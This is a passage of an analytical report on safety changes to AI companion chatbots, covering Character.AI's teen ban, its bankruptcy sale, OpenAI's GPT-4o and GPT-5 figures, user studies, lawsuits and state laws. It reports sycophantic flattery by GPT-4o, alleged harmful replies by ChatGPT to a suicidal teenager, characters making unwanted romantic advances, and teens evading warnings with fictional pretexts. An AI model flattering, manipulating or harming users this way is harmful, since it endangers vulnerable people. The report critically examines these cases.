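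Public traffic figures don't show how many teenagers stopped using Character.AI after the ban. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* gives about 184 million website visits a month from around the time of the ban, and Kentucky's complaint, two months later, gives over 180 million. The similarity doesn't establish that few people left, because the complaint may have used data from before the ban, and neither figure includes app visits or separates teenagers from adults.

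Some under-18s probably stayed on Character.AI by passing as adults. To find them, the company planned to start with its own tool for analysing users' behaviour and outside services such as Persona. If those failed, it would ask for a facial scan or identity document. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the plan the day after the announcement.

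The company's tool may miss some of the children the ban was most meant to protect, because it relies partly on which characters a user chooses. A 15-year-old who talks to cartoon heroes is fairly easy to identify, but one who talks to an adult romantic character every night looks more like an adult. Teenagers who learn how the tool works can also choose different characters to avoid being identified.

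The other problem is that the tool can mistake adults for children. Suppose that 2 million of 20 million users give an age under 18, and another 500,000 are under 18 but claim to be adults. If the tool catches 80% of those 500,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the 17.5 million actual adults, it would flag 400,000 children and 875,000 adults. More than two-thirds of the people asked to prove their age would be adults, and 100,000 children would still be chatting. These error rates are illustrative, because Character.AI does not appear to have published its own.

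Comparing teenagers with adults would not cleanly isolate the ban's effect either. 404 Media describes a revolt among Character.AI users over advertising, usage limits and "frustrating guardrails", all of which affected adults too. If both groups became unhappier in the same year, a researcher would struggle to separate the effect of the ban from the effect of these other changes.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

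Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Under American law, this lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts or sells its assets. In a blog post that month, *An Update on Character.ai*, the company told users that it hoped for a buyer who would keep the platform going and that it would otherwise wind it down.

According to Bot Mutiny, the company told the court that it could no longer support the business because of its high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits, and dealings with regulators. The company's finances do not show that safety features ruined it or that it failed because its product was harmful.

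From January to August 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits, or about $9.5 million a month. In its best month, it took in $5.3 million from all sources. Even if it had taken in that much every month and had no legal costs, it would have lost about $4.2 million a month. Koebler reports that the company acknowledges in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

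The company had already cut its computing bill from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to about $7 million in 2026, partly by adapting models that anyone can download instead of developing its own. Some of what users disliked about the new models may therefore have come from cost-cutting rather than safety work, although the two arrived together.

The ban on open-ended chat may have saved the company money, because the average user cost more to serve than they brought in. If under-18s were 10% of users, and chatted and paid as much as everyone else, barring them would have cut about $1 million from the $10 million that the company spent on computing each month in 2025. The lost revenue would have been at most about $0.5 million a month, a tenth of what the company earned in its best month. This is a rough estimate that leaves out the computing power Stories needs, the cost of age checks, and the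 risk that a shrinking user base puts off investors.

Legal costs still contributed, but they came from alleged harm to users rather than from the safety features. The company settled several of the families' lawsuits in January 2026. Introducing better protections earlier might have avoided some of those costs, but how much is unknown because the public figures don't separate legal costs from other spending.

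### The sale of the platform and its chats

Smirks and Pangs, the company chosen to buy the platform, was incorporated in November 2026. Character.AI named it as the opening bidder the next day, at $10 million. The judge let the bid go ahead only if Character.AI revealed who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

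The winning bid for Character.AI's app and ongoing business was worth over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Immersive Holdings is the backup buyer for the platform. The court had not approved either deal as of 5 December, but Character.AI expects to complete both around 31 December.

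Regulators have fought mainly over users' conversations. In October, 40 attorneys general asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions to any sale, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, wanted an independent privacy ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

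In late November, a coalition of 42 attorneys general formally opposed the sale. The records cover more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and users the company flagged also have risk scores. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) warned that under the proposed terms the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could resell the data.

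Excluding under-18 accounts from the sale answers part of this objection. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, adults' chats will go to the buyer so that these users can continue with the same characters. The announcement doesn't cover what will happen to the excluded under-18 data. The exclusion also depends on the ages Character.AI has on record, so the buyer will probably also receive the chats of a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult.

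The buyer also gets the company's models, which may have been trained on minors' chats. Character.AI had told eSafety that it used customers' conversations for training. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale of both data and models until it knows how the company built them. A pause would protect users' privacy, but a company losing millions of dollars a month may not be able to wait long. If it closed suddenly, that would hurt users in a different way.

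The buyer also takes over the safety features. The announcement includes a promise that the buyer will maintain "high safety and privacy standards", but no commitment to any particular feature. Without a legal requirement or a court order, a new owner under pressure to make a profit could weaken the filters.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI changed ChatGPT while facing a lawsuit from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself. In October 2025, it published figures on an update to GPT-5, the model ChatGPT used at the time. These figures remain among the most detailed any company has released about a safety change to a live chatbot.

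OpenAI reported how many weekly users showed possible signs of three problems. It also estimated how much the update reduced undesired replies, meaning those that did not fully meet its own standards. The last two columns show how often the old and new versions met those standards in an automated test on difficult conversations.

| Problem | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired replies in actual use | Old version met standard | New version met standard |
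|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 80% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. General assistants may therefore have more users in crisis than any companion app.

OpenAI did not publish the rate of bad replies in actual use before the 65% fall. A drop from 20% to 7% would prevent ten times as many bad replies as a drop from 2% to 0.7%, though both are falls of 65%. OpenAI did publish starting rates for its automated test, but it chose conversations that were hard for its models, so those rates don't apply to ordinary use.

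Clinicians' ratings offer some support that doesn't depend on an automated judge. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an earlier model. But OpenAI recruited the clinicians and set the standards, and the clinicians often disagreed among themselves about individual answers.

The figures are good evidence that ChatGPT's replies changed, but weak evidence about what happened to users afterward. OpenAI did not report whether users in crisis called a hotline, told a friend, started rewording their messages or left for another chatbot. Replies can also get worse again, as the drop in hotline referrals after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens suggests.

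### The backlash over GPT-4o

OpenAI had already learned that its tests could miss a harmful change. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too much, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had done well in automated tests and users in a small live comparison had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

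The live comparison was a randomised experiment, usually the best kind of evidence, but it measured the wrong outcome. If a company asks only whether users like a reply, a companion that agrees with everything they say will tend to get higher ratings.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some grieved for GPT-4o as a friend or partner. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. When OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations to a different model in September, users who noticed the change in tone protested again.

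OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day by then. Because ChatGPT has so many users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, probably including many of those most attached to the model.

The users who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted to keep a model that clinicians had rated as more dangerous in a crisis. Neither their preference nor the ratings are enough to establish whether the model was good for them. Most conversations with GPT-4o were not about suicide, and someone who used it for company every evening and never had a crisis could have been worse off after its removal. OpenAI could have studied this by following GPT-4o users before and after February.

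### Meta's halt to AI characters for teenagers

Meta offers both a general assistant and AI characters with their own personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to turn off teenagers' private chats with the characters. In January 2026 it said that in the coming weeks it would stop all teenagers from using the characters until a new version with parental controls was ready. The halt covered people who had given a teenage birthday and those Meta suspected were teenagers based on its age prediction technology. Teenagers could still use the assistant.

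Meta described this as a pause and gave no date for the characters' return. It does not seem to have published how many teenagers were affected or what they did next. Because the assistant stayed available in the same apps, Meta could count how many teenagers who had confided in a character began to confide in the assistant, and check whether the assistant handled those conversations better. Character.AI could not similarly track users who left for another company.

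### Withdrawing a companion gradually

Making a product safer can hurt users who are already attached to it. Replika users felt they had lost a partner when the company added a content filter, and ChatGPT users felt a similar loss when a better model replaced the one they knew. A study by Do and colleagues, based on Reddit posts, also suggests that such changes can hurt attached users. The people harmed are often those the change was meant to protect, since heavy users and lonely users are the most exposed to a companion's faults.

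Companies have given very different amounts of notice:

- Replika's users got none before the filter arrived.
- Under-18s on Character.AI had just under four weeks, with a falling daily limit.
- GPT-4o's users got none in August 2025 and about two weeks in February 2026.

We can't tell from the reactions which approach was best, because the products and users differed too much. Gradually lowering the time limit seems sensible because it gives teenagers time to find something else to do in the evening, but it could also make the remaining minutes feel more precious. The company could find out by giving randomly chosen groups one month's or three months' notice and asking them how they felt after their access ended.

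The right amount of notice depends on the danger. If a character is sending sexual messages to children or describing methods of suicide, the company should stop it the same day, because the harm would continue during any notice period. A companion that is merely too flattering or possessive does its damage slowly, so a few months' notice for existing users is reasonable.

During that period the company could tell users plainly what will change and when, let them save their conversations, and explain how to reach a person if they are struggling. The crisis protocol should stay available through the last message and afterwards, since users may struggle most once the companion has gone. Making the companion colder beforehand may be a mistake, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who said goodbye to the coldest model were the most likely to feel worse afterwards.

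A bankrupt company can't easily pay for this kind of care, which takes months of computing and extra support staff. If no one had made a suitable bid for Character.AI, about 20 million people could have lost their characters at once, with much less preparation than the under-18s had.

### Records that could show whether harm fell

Companies and a few other organisations hold most of the information needed to judge these changes.

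| Question | Useful records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Did barred users return as adults? | Devices and IP addresses shared by closed and new accounts | The companion company |
| How often were age checks wrong? | Results of appeals, and a random sample of users with confirmed ages | The company and its age-check provider |
| Did users switch to other apps? | App installations and screen time | Apple, Google and rival companies |
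| Did crises become rarer? | Risk scores, surveys outside the app and hospital records | The company, researchers and health services |

The first two questions need no new research on users' feelings. Character.AI could answer the first, at least roughly, by searching its own database. If someone opens a new adult account on the same phone a day after a ban and goes straight to the same character, that is fairly convincing evidence that the banned user has returned. A shared IP address is not proof, since a teenager and a parent may use the same home connection.

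Establishing whether harm fell requires a comparison group. The age limit provides one, because someone aged 17 years and 11 months is very similar to someone who has just turned 18, but only the first lost open-ended chat in November 2025. Researchers could survey both groups before and shortly after such a ban and calculate:

effect of the ban = change among 17-year-olds − change among 18-year-olds

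If the share sleeping badly fell from 30% to 26% among the 17-year-olds and from 28% to 27% among the 18-year-olds, the estimated effect would be a fall of three percentage points (−4 minus −1). Subtracting the change among 18-year-olds removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as exams or a worse model.

Character.AI was large enough for such a study. If its 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors were spread evenly over ages 13 to 17, about 35,000 account holders would turn 18 each month. Many accounts are probably inactive, but a study needs only about 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a small change in loneliness. The researchers would have to act quickly, because the 17-year-olds regain access when they turn 18. They would also have to use the ages people gave before the announcement, because some 17-year-olds would have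 a reason to lie about their age afterwards.

This method would miss effects on 13-year-olds, who may react differently, and would be too small to detect a change in deaths.

The attorneys general want to keep a buyer from getting the same records that researchers would need to answer these questions. Giving researchers millions of private chats would raise the same privacy problem. An independent custodian could hold the records, run agreed calculations and release only totals, such as the number of barred users who came back. The court would need to arrange this soon for Character.AI, because a buyer has little reason to pay for such a study and deleting the under-18 data would destroy much of the evidence about the ban.

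## Surveys, users' accounts and court cases

Companies rarely publish the records that could show whether safety features reduce harm, so outsiders rely heavily on reports from users and bereaved families. In surveys, researchers ask everyone the same questions, while in studies of online forums they collect whatever people chose to write. Lawsuits provide far more detail about one person, but each side picks the details that help its case.

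### Who writes about a chatbot

Surveys can estimate how common an experience is if the sample is representative, although people may misjudge their own lives. Forum posts can't, because people with something dramatic to report are more likely to post. If a chatbot seriously harmed 1% of its users, and they were 20 times as likely as other users to post about the chatbot, they would make up about 17% of the people posting.

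The bias can also run the other way, since some people are too ashamed to post and those who have died cannot. Other forum members also influence what users write. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), Huang, Stodolska and Sultana examined Reddit discussions about emotional support from chatbots and found that replies could legitimise a user's reliance on AI or challenge it. The same user might therefore describe an experience differently in a forum for people with AI partners than in one for people trying to quit. The researchers state that they did not aim for results that apply to users in general.

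### Signs of addiction in users' posts

For *Frictionless Love* (2026), Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit forums about AI companions. About 62% came from the Replika forum, which dates from 2017, so many posts describe much older technology. The researchers took only posts rated highly by other users from the far larger Character.AI forum, so the sample could include popular jokes while leaving out lonely users' posts that nobody read.

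A language model, Llama 3.3, searched the posts for exchanges in which a user expressed a need and the companion responded. It found 8,207, or about one for every 30 posts. It gave the companion in each exchange a single role, such as friend or coach, and the researchers grouped these into ten. The model also looked for six signs of addiction:

- the companion dominates the user's thoughts and routines
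- the user relies on it to change their mood
- attachment grows
- stopping causes anxiety
- use disrupts work or relationships
- attempts to quit fail

| Companion's role | Share of exchanges | Signs that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 36% | Disrupted life (17%) |
| Romantic partner | 31% | Mood change (38%), dominated thoughts (29%), attachment (15%) |
| Coach | 13% | Disrupted life (25%) |
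| Guardian | about 5% | Disrupted life (19%) |
| Soulmate | 2% | Dominated thoughts (32%) |

The percentages in the last column describe exchanges within each role, not rates of addiction among users. The definitions are also broad. One user wrote that they were blushing and distracted at work after sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito. The researchers give this post as an example of two signs of addiction, mood change and dominated thoughts, but many people in a new relationship would show both.

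The model listed 10,852 harms and 11,245 benefits in the 8,207 exchanges. An average of more than one harm per exchange seems high, and may be partly due to the instructions, which required the model to complete a sentence beginning "the post's author was harmed by the AI because" or answer "none".

Agarwal and colleagues checked the addiction labels against human judgements on 40 exchanges and found them 80% accurate. The 20% error rate is large compared with the 8-point gap between coaches (25%) and friends (17%).

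Even if that gap is real, coaching chatbots may not be disrupting people's lives. People often look for a coach because their work or a relationship is already going badly, and they would mention this in a post even if the chatbot had nothing to do with it. The study did not follow users over time, so it can't separate these explanations.

In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied 2,428 posts from 2023 to 2025 on two forums whose members already see AI as a problem. One forum is for people who feel addicted to chatbots, and the other covers the dangers of AI in general, including human extinction. Language models assigned each post one of 14 themes, and the researchers do not report checking these labels against a human reader's.

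The paper concludes that 38.57% of all posts were about difficulties with self-regulation, which includes dependence, relapse and coping. But that percentage is a share of only 1,185 posts, the total of the published counts, which is less than half the sample. The paper does not explain why the counts fall short of the full sample. The figure also depends on how many posts come from each of the two forums, because adding more posts about extinction would lower it even if users were just as dependent.

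The individual accounts are more useful than the percentages. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot and thought talking to a single, consistent companion had strengthened their attachment. Others felt manipulated or "pushed away" when an update changed their companion's behaviour, much as Replika users did in 2023.

Another user had been dependent on AI for about a year when the chatbot wrote something so upsetting that they felt intense guilt and shame, which gave them a reason to stop. An auditor would rightly count that reply as a failure, although it may have helped end the dependence.

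Some people who wanted to quit rebuilt their days around exercise and seeing other people, or deleted their social media accounts along with the chatbot. Zhu and colleagues also found that users often resisted being treated as irrational, even while describing their distress. A tool to help people cut down could therefore, for instance, let users set their own goals instead of telling them they have a problem.

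### What young people made on Character.AI

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, by Annabel Blake, Marcus Carter and Eduardo Velloso, describes uses that have little to do with addiction. The researchers spent eight months in Character.AI's official community on Discord, a chat platform, before the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat. They analysed 4,172 posts in which members introduced themselves. Half of these members said they were 13 to 17, and 22 said they were under 13, the platform's minimum age, though nobody could verify the ages.

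The introductions show who the members were, but the findings about why they used the platform come mainly from 148 other posts by under-18s. The researchers sorted these posts into themes by hand and refined the themes in fortnightly discussions. In The Conversation, they give the sample as 2,236 posts, which appears to combine the 148 with 2,088 introductions by teenagers. Using the larger number makes the evidence on motives look stronger than it is.

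They group the motives under three headings:

- Restoration means seeking comfort. Teenagers made "comfort bots" for period pain, break-ups and exams. One character reassured a worried user and encouraged them to talk to a friend at school.
- Exploration includes making up stories and testing limits. One teenager developed a plot long enough for three books, and others enjoyed insulting a bully.
- Transformation means working through real experiences or trying out an identity. A 17-year-old created a foster care agent who stood up for children, and another user made a therapist for transgender people who had not come out.

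Some teenagers deliberately made sad or cruel characters so they could cry or let out anger. A tester might reasonably call such a character harmful without knowing that a 15-year-old had written it for that purpose. The researchers don't claim that all such play is harmless.

After the ban, teenagers could still have adventures in Stories, but they could no longer rehearse a difficult conversation in their own words. The data come from before the ban, so they can't show how many teenagers missed these uses or found them elsewhere. The benefits, such as better writing, are also self-reported.

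People who join a product's official community are likely to be enthusiasts, and they choose what to tell their peers. Boyfriend and girlfriend characters were popular on the platform but hardly came up in the posts, which Blake and colleagues suggest could be because of privacy or stigma. Evidence from a more anonymous forum supports them. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help analyse 22,374 discussions from the Character.AI forum on Reddit, and found emotional outcomes including both attachment and embarrassment. People who are embarrassed by an attachment are unlikely to mention it when introducing themselves.

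In March 2025, some members of the Discord community ran a poll on the youngest age at which someone should use Character.AI unsupervised. Of about 4,000 voters, 56.9% chose 17. Some adults may have voted that way because they blamed children for the stricter filters.

### Different limits for romance and stories

Teenagers on Discord complained that the platform was both too strict and too lax. Its filters interrupted fantasy violence, such as a dragon attacking a village, but characters made unsolicited romantic advances. One user was playing a 16-year-old who wanted comfort from a foster father, and the foster father kept trying to touch her. Others reported the same problem with characters meant to be siblings. One user wanted the bot to ask for consent before starting a romance.

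These complaints support separate limits for romance and for violence in stories. A company could keep romance off in every role until an adult turns it on, while allowing teenagers roughly the violence found in games for their age. This would have suited the users who complained better than a single strictness setting.

Agarwal and colleagues propose stricter regulation for high-risk roles such as romantic partners. Their results make that harder to justify, because disruption to users' lives was more prominent among those who used coaches. A rule limited to romantic companions would not cover people who let a chatbot coach make all their decisions.

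Roles also change during a conversation. A 14-year-old on Discord used characters for role-play, for venting and sometimes just to cause chaos. According to Blake and colleagues, the boy at the centre of the 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI played a fictional character himself when he talked to one from *Game of Thrones*, and the role-play came to include deeply personal matters. If the company had correctly labelled that chat as creative and relaxed its safeguards as a result, the decision would have been dangerous.

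It therefore makes more sense to set initial limits by the character's role and then adjust them according to what happens in the chat. The crisis protocol should be the same for every role. Limits on attachment should apply whenever a character discourages someone from seeing friends, whether it plays a girlfriend or a ship's captain.

The timing of a chatbot's advice also matters. In one post that Agarwal and colleagues quote, a user told a companion called Riku about something good that had happened. Riku thanked the user but said they also had to meet people and tell "real people" about their life, which left the user "in shock". Encouraging contact with others is sensible, but Riku could have congratulated the user first and asked whom they planned to tell.

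### The Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that its chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death.

At the time, the platform displayed a notice above chats saying that everything characters say is made up. The notice evidently did not prevent the user from forming a strong attachment, but nobody can tell from one case whether he would have been more attached without it.

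Character.AI had no pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline when Setzer died, and announced one around the time of the lawsuit. The separate model for teenagers and the activity reports for parents also came after his death. His case therefore shows that the platform was open to 14-year-olds without these features, but not whether the features work.

Character.AI argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the case continue. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence on what the chatbot did or what caused the death.

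### The Raine case

Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August, and included his conversations with ChatGPT as evidence. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and started confiding suicidal thoughts to it in November. By their account, ChatGPT encouraged him to think positively at first, but from January it gave him dangerous information.

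Unlike Character.AI in early 2024, ChatGPT had several of the relevant safeguards. The parents' allegations concern how these worked together.

| Safeguard | Was it there? | What the parents allege |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to seek help | Yes, and ChatGPT gave it repeatedly | ChatGPT also discouraged him from confiding in his family |
| Monitoring for self-harm | Yes, and it flagged his messages repeatedly | OpenAI took no action |
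| Automatic end to conversations about suicide | No, OpenAI had removed it before launching GPT-4o | Dangerous conversations continued |
| Parental controls | No, OpenAI added them after the lawsuit | His parents did not learn of the conversations until after his death |

The parents also allege that OpenAI had instructed the model to "assume best intentions", and that this made it less likely to treat a message as a sign of suicide risk.

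In November 2025, OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, and that he had got around its warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had found information elsewhere, including on another AI platform. According to the company, he had told people close to him, who he said ignored him. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The case is pending.

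Both sides say that ChatGPT repeatedly advised him to get help. OpenAI cites the number of referrals in its defence, but more than 100 referrals would also mean that the system had more than 100 chances to try something else. If the parents are right that the system kept flagging his messages, then it detected the risk, and the failure came at the last step of the crisis protocol, when a person should step in.

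OpenAI's point about fictional excuses has a similar drawback. A teenager who gets past a warning by saying he is writing a story has broken the rules, but the company has also built a weak safeguard. The weakness is hard to fix because many teenagers on Character.AI who say they are building a character really are.

### Lawsuits by the states

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026. In October, a coalition of attorneys general drew on that complaint in a notice to the bankruptcy court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the coalition says the company marketed its chatbots as harmless entertainment while knowing they posed serious safety risks. The notice is not a lawsuit. Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually continue a case to enforce its consumer protection laws. The state may still have trouble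 collecting any money.

Several states had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia's lawsuit and found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states call the company's limits on minors incomplete and note that a buyer could reverse these limits because they are voluntary. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company has described its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s as more conservative in many respects than its peers' measures.

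OpenAI faces similar lawsuits from nine states. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main allegations in the October lawsuits:

- OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not.
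- Users can easily get around some of its safeguards.
- The company used flattery and imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent.
- It collected children's data without proper consent or adequate checks on age.

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has yet decided whether the states are right.

The states behind the eight October lawsuits share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages, so the lawsuits are not eight independent findings. The complaints also cover much more than companionship, from bad tax advice to AI agents that commit computer crimes.

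A state's lawsuit may still reveal more about safety features than a family's. To show that a company misled consumers, a state usually has to compare the company's claims with what the company knew, and need not prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. If OpenAI had internal tests showing that a safeguard often failed, lawyers could demand them. A state's settlement can also change a product for every user, whereas a family's may change nothing outside the case.

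Private lawsuits are also increasing. On 14 October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four lawsuits against OpenAI, in addition to the dozen they had already filed. California courts have combined many of the earlier ones into a single proceeding. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs.

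### Why a death does not establish the cause

A death after months of heavy chatbot use is not enough to show that the chatbot caused it. As with loneliness among heavy users, the person's distress may have come before the heavy use, or something else, such as illness, may have led to both.

A platform with many users will also have some who die by suicide for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Slightly fewer than 1 in 10,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a platform with 20 million users would have about 2,000 suicides a year among them even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, there would be about 2,100, and if it lowered the risk by 5%, about 1,900. In all three scenarios, some grieving families would find disturbing conversations on a phone, so the number of lawsuits could not show whether the chatbot raised the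 risk, lowered it or had no effect.

But a history of suicidal thoughts doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, because a death can have several causes and vulnerable people are the most likely to be affected by a bad reply. OpenAI's argument that Raine was already at risk makes it harder to say that ChatGPT caused his death, but crisis protocols exist for users who are at risk.

### What a single case can reveal

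Investigators can often identify a design failure without determining what caused a death or whether a working safeguard would have prevented it. They can use chat logs to establish whether ChatGPT suggested a hotline and what it said next, and company records to establish whether a classifier flagged a message and whether anybody read the alert.

The evidence has to be complete, however, because plaintiffs' lawyers select the most damaging exchanges and the company selects the referrals. Either side's filing may therefore give a misleading picture of several months of chat. Complaints can also be wrong about the product, as Kentucky's seems to have been about Character.AI's parental controls.

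Independent experts with access to the full logs could also use them to test newer versions of the chatbot. With the family's permission, they could replay the user's messages and record when each safeguard responds. This could show whether the company has fixed the fault that the case exposed, but not what the person would have done after a different reply. To find out how common the fault is, the company would have to search other conversations for the same sequence, such as repeated flags with no human review.

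### The cases that never reach a court

People sue over failures, so court records can't show how often a safeguard works. If a 16-year-old sees a hotline number, calls it and recovers, nobody sues, and the company may never find out. A feature that saved 99 people out of 100 would appear in court records only in the case of the one person it failed.

Court cases are also a poor guide to which safeguards are worth having. A company that has been sued has a strong reason to fix the fault named in the complaint, but less reason to keep a helpful feature whose benefits get little attention, especially if some users find it annoying.

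Some forum posts describe apparent successes. One user with an eating disorder wrote that a companion called Eleanor encouraged them to eat and keep taking their medication. This account may be true, but the user can't know how they would have done without Eleanor, just as a bereaved parent can't know what would have happened without the chatbot.

Crisis lines could collect better evidence fairly cheaply by asking callers, once they are safe, what led them to call and whether a chatbot gave them the number. If companies also published how often their chatbots showed the crisis line's number, researchers could estimate how often a referral leads to a call. They would still need follow-up surveys to find out whether the call helped.

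## Laws that require safety features and how compliance is checked

In 2025, American states began to require safety features in companion chatbots by law. Their laws and the main federal proposal follow four models, and each model requires a different kind of proof of compliance.

| Model | Example | Main duty | What a company has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and crisis protocol | New York's 2025 law, California's SB 243 | Tell users they are talking to an AI, and refer those in crisis | That the notices and the protocol exist |
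| Detailed design duties | California's Adam's Law | Limit memory, notifications, time and certain behaviour for minors | That it assessed the risks and followed its policies |
| Capability | Connecticut's 2026 law | Offer minors no companion that could foreseeably do certain harmful things | That such harm is not foreseeable |
| Exclusion | The federal GUARD Act (a bill) | Keep minors away from AI companions | That its users are adults |

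### Disclosure and crisis protocols

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to the public radio station WSHU (2025), companies must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer those users to a crisis centre, and remind all users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties, which help fund suicide prevention.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. A company may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include crisis referrals, and the company must publish it.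 Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

If a company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing chat. The notice must suggest a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human. The highest average use of Character.AI that Claypool reports is 93 minutes a day, so a typical user would never see the notice. No published trial appears to show that it helps the users who do.

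From July 2027, companies must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data.

The number of referrals will reveal very little about harm. In the earlier example of a million users, 1,500 are at risk and the detector flags 11,335. If each flagged user gets one referral, the company's count would change as follows:

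| Situation | Referrals | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11,335 | |
| Half as many users are at risk | about 10,670 | −6% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | about 2,350 | −79% |

Halving the number of people at risk would barely change the reported number of referrals. A better detector would cut that number by nearly four-fifths, even though just as many people at risk would get a referral. SB 243 also limits the report to the items listed in the law, so a company can't include how many users it has or what happened after the referrals.

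### Adam's Law: ages and risk assessments

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July. It keeps SB 243's crisis protocol for all users and replaces the earlier law's rules for minors with much more detailed ones (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that apps will mostly rely on a signal from the phone. Another California law requires operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account and to send apps a signal showing whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. Websites often get no such signal, so they must have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor before withholding the protections for children.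 The state's proposed rules would let websites use facial analysis or identity documents for this, but not rely on the age a user states. If operating systems accept whatever age someone types in, a child could get into an app more easily than a website.

A company that sells romantic companions would probably not want to treat every user as a child, because the protections for children rule out romance. If it excludes minors, it only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Adam's Law may therefore work much like a ban on minors for many companion apps.

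Companies that let minors use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot or substantially modifying an existing one. They must summarise their test results, explain their methods and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. A company that relies only on public benchmarks must justify that choice.

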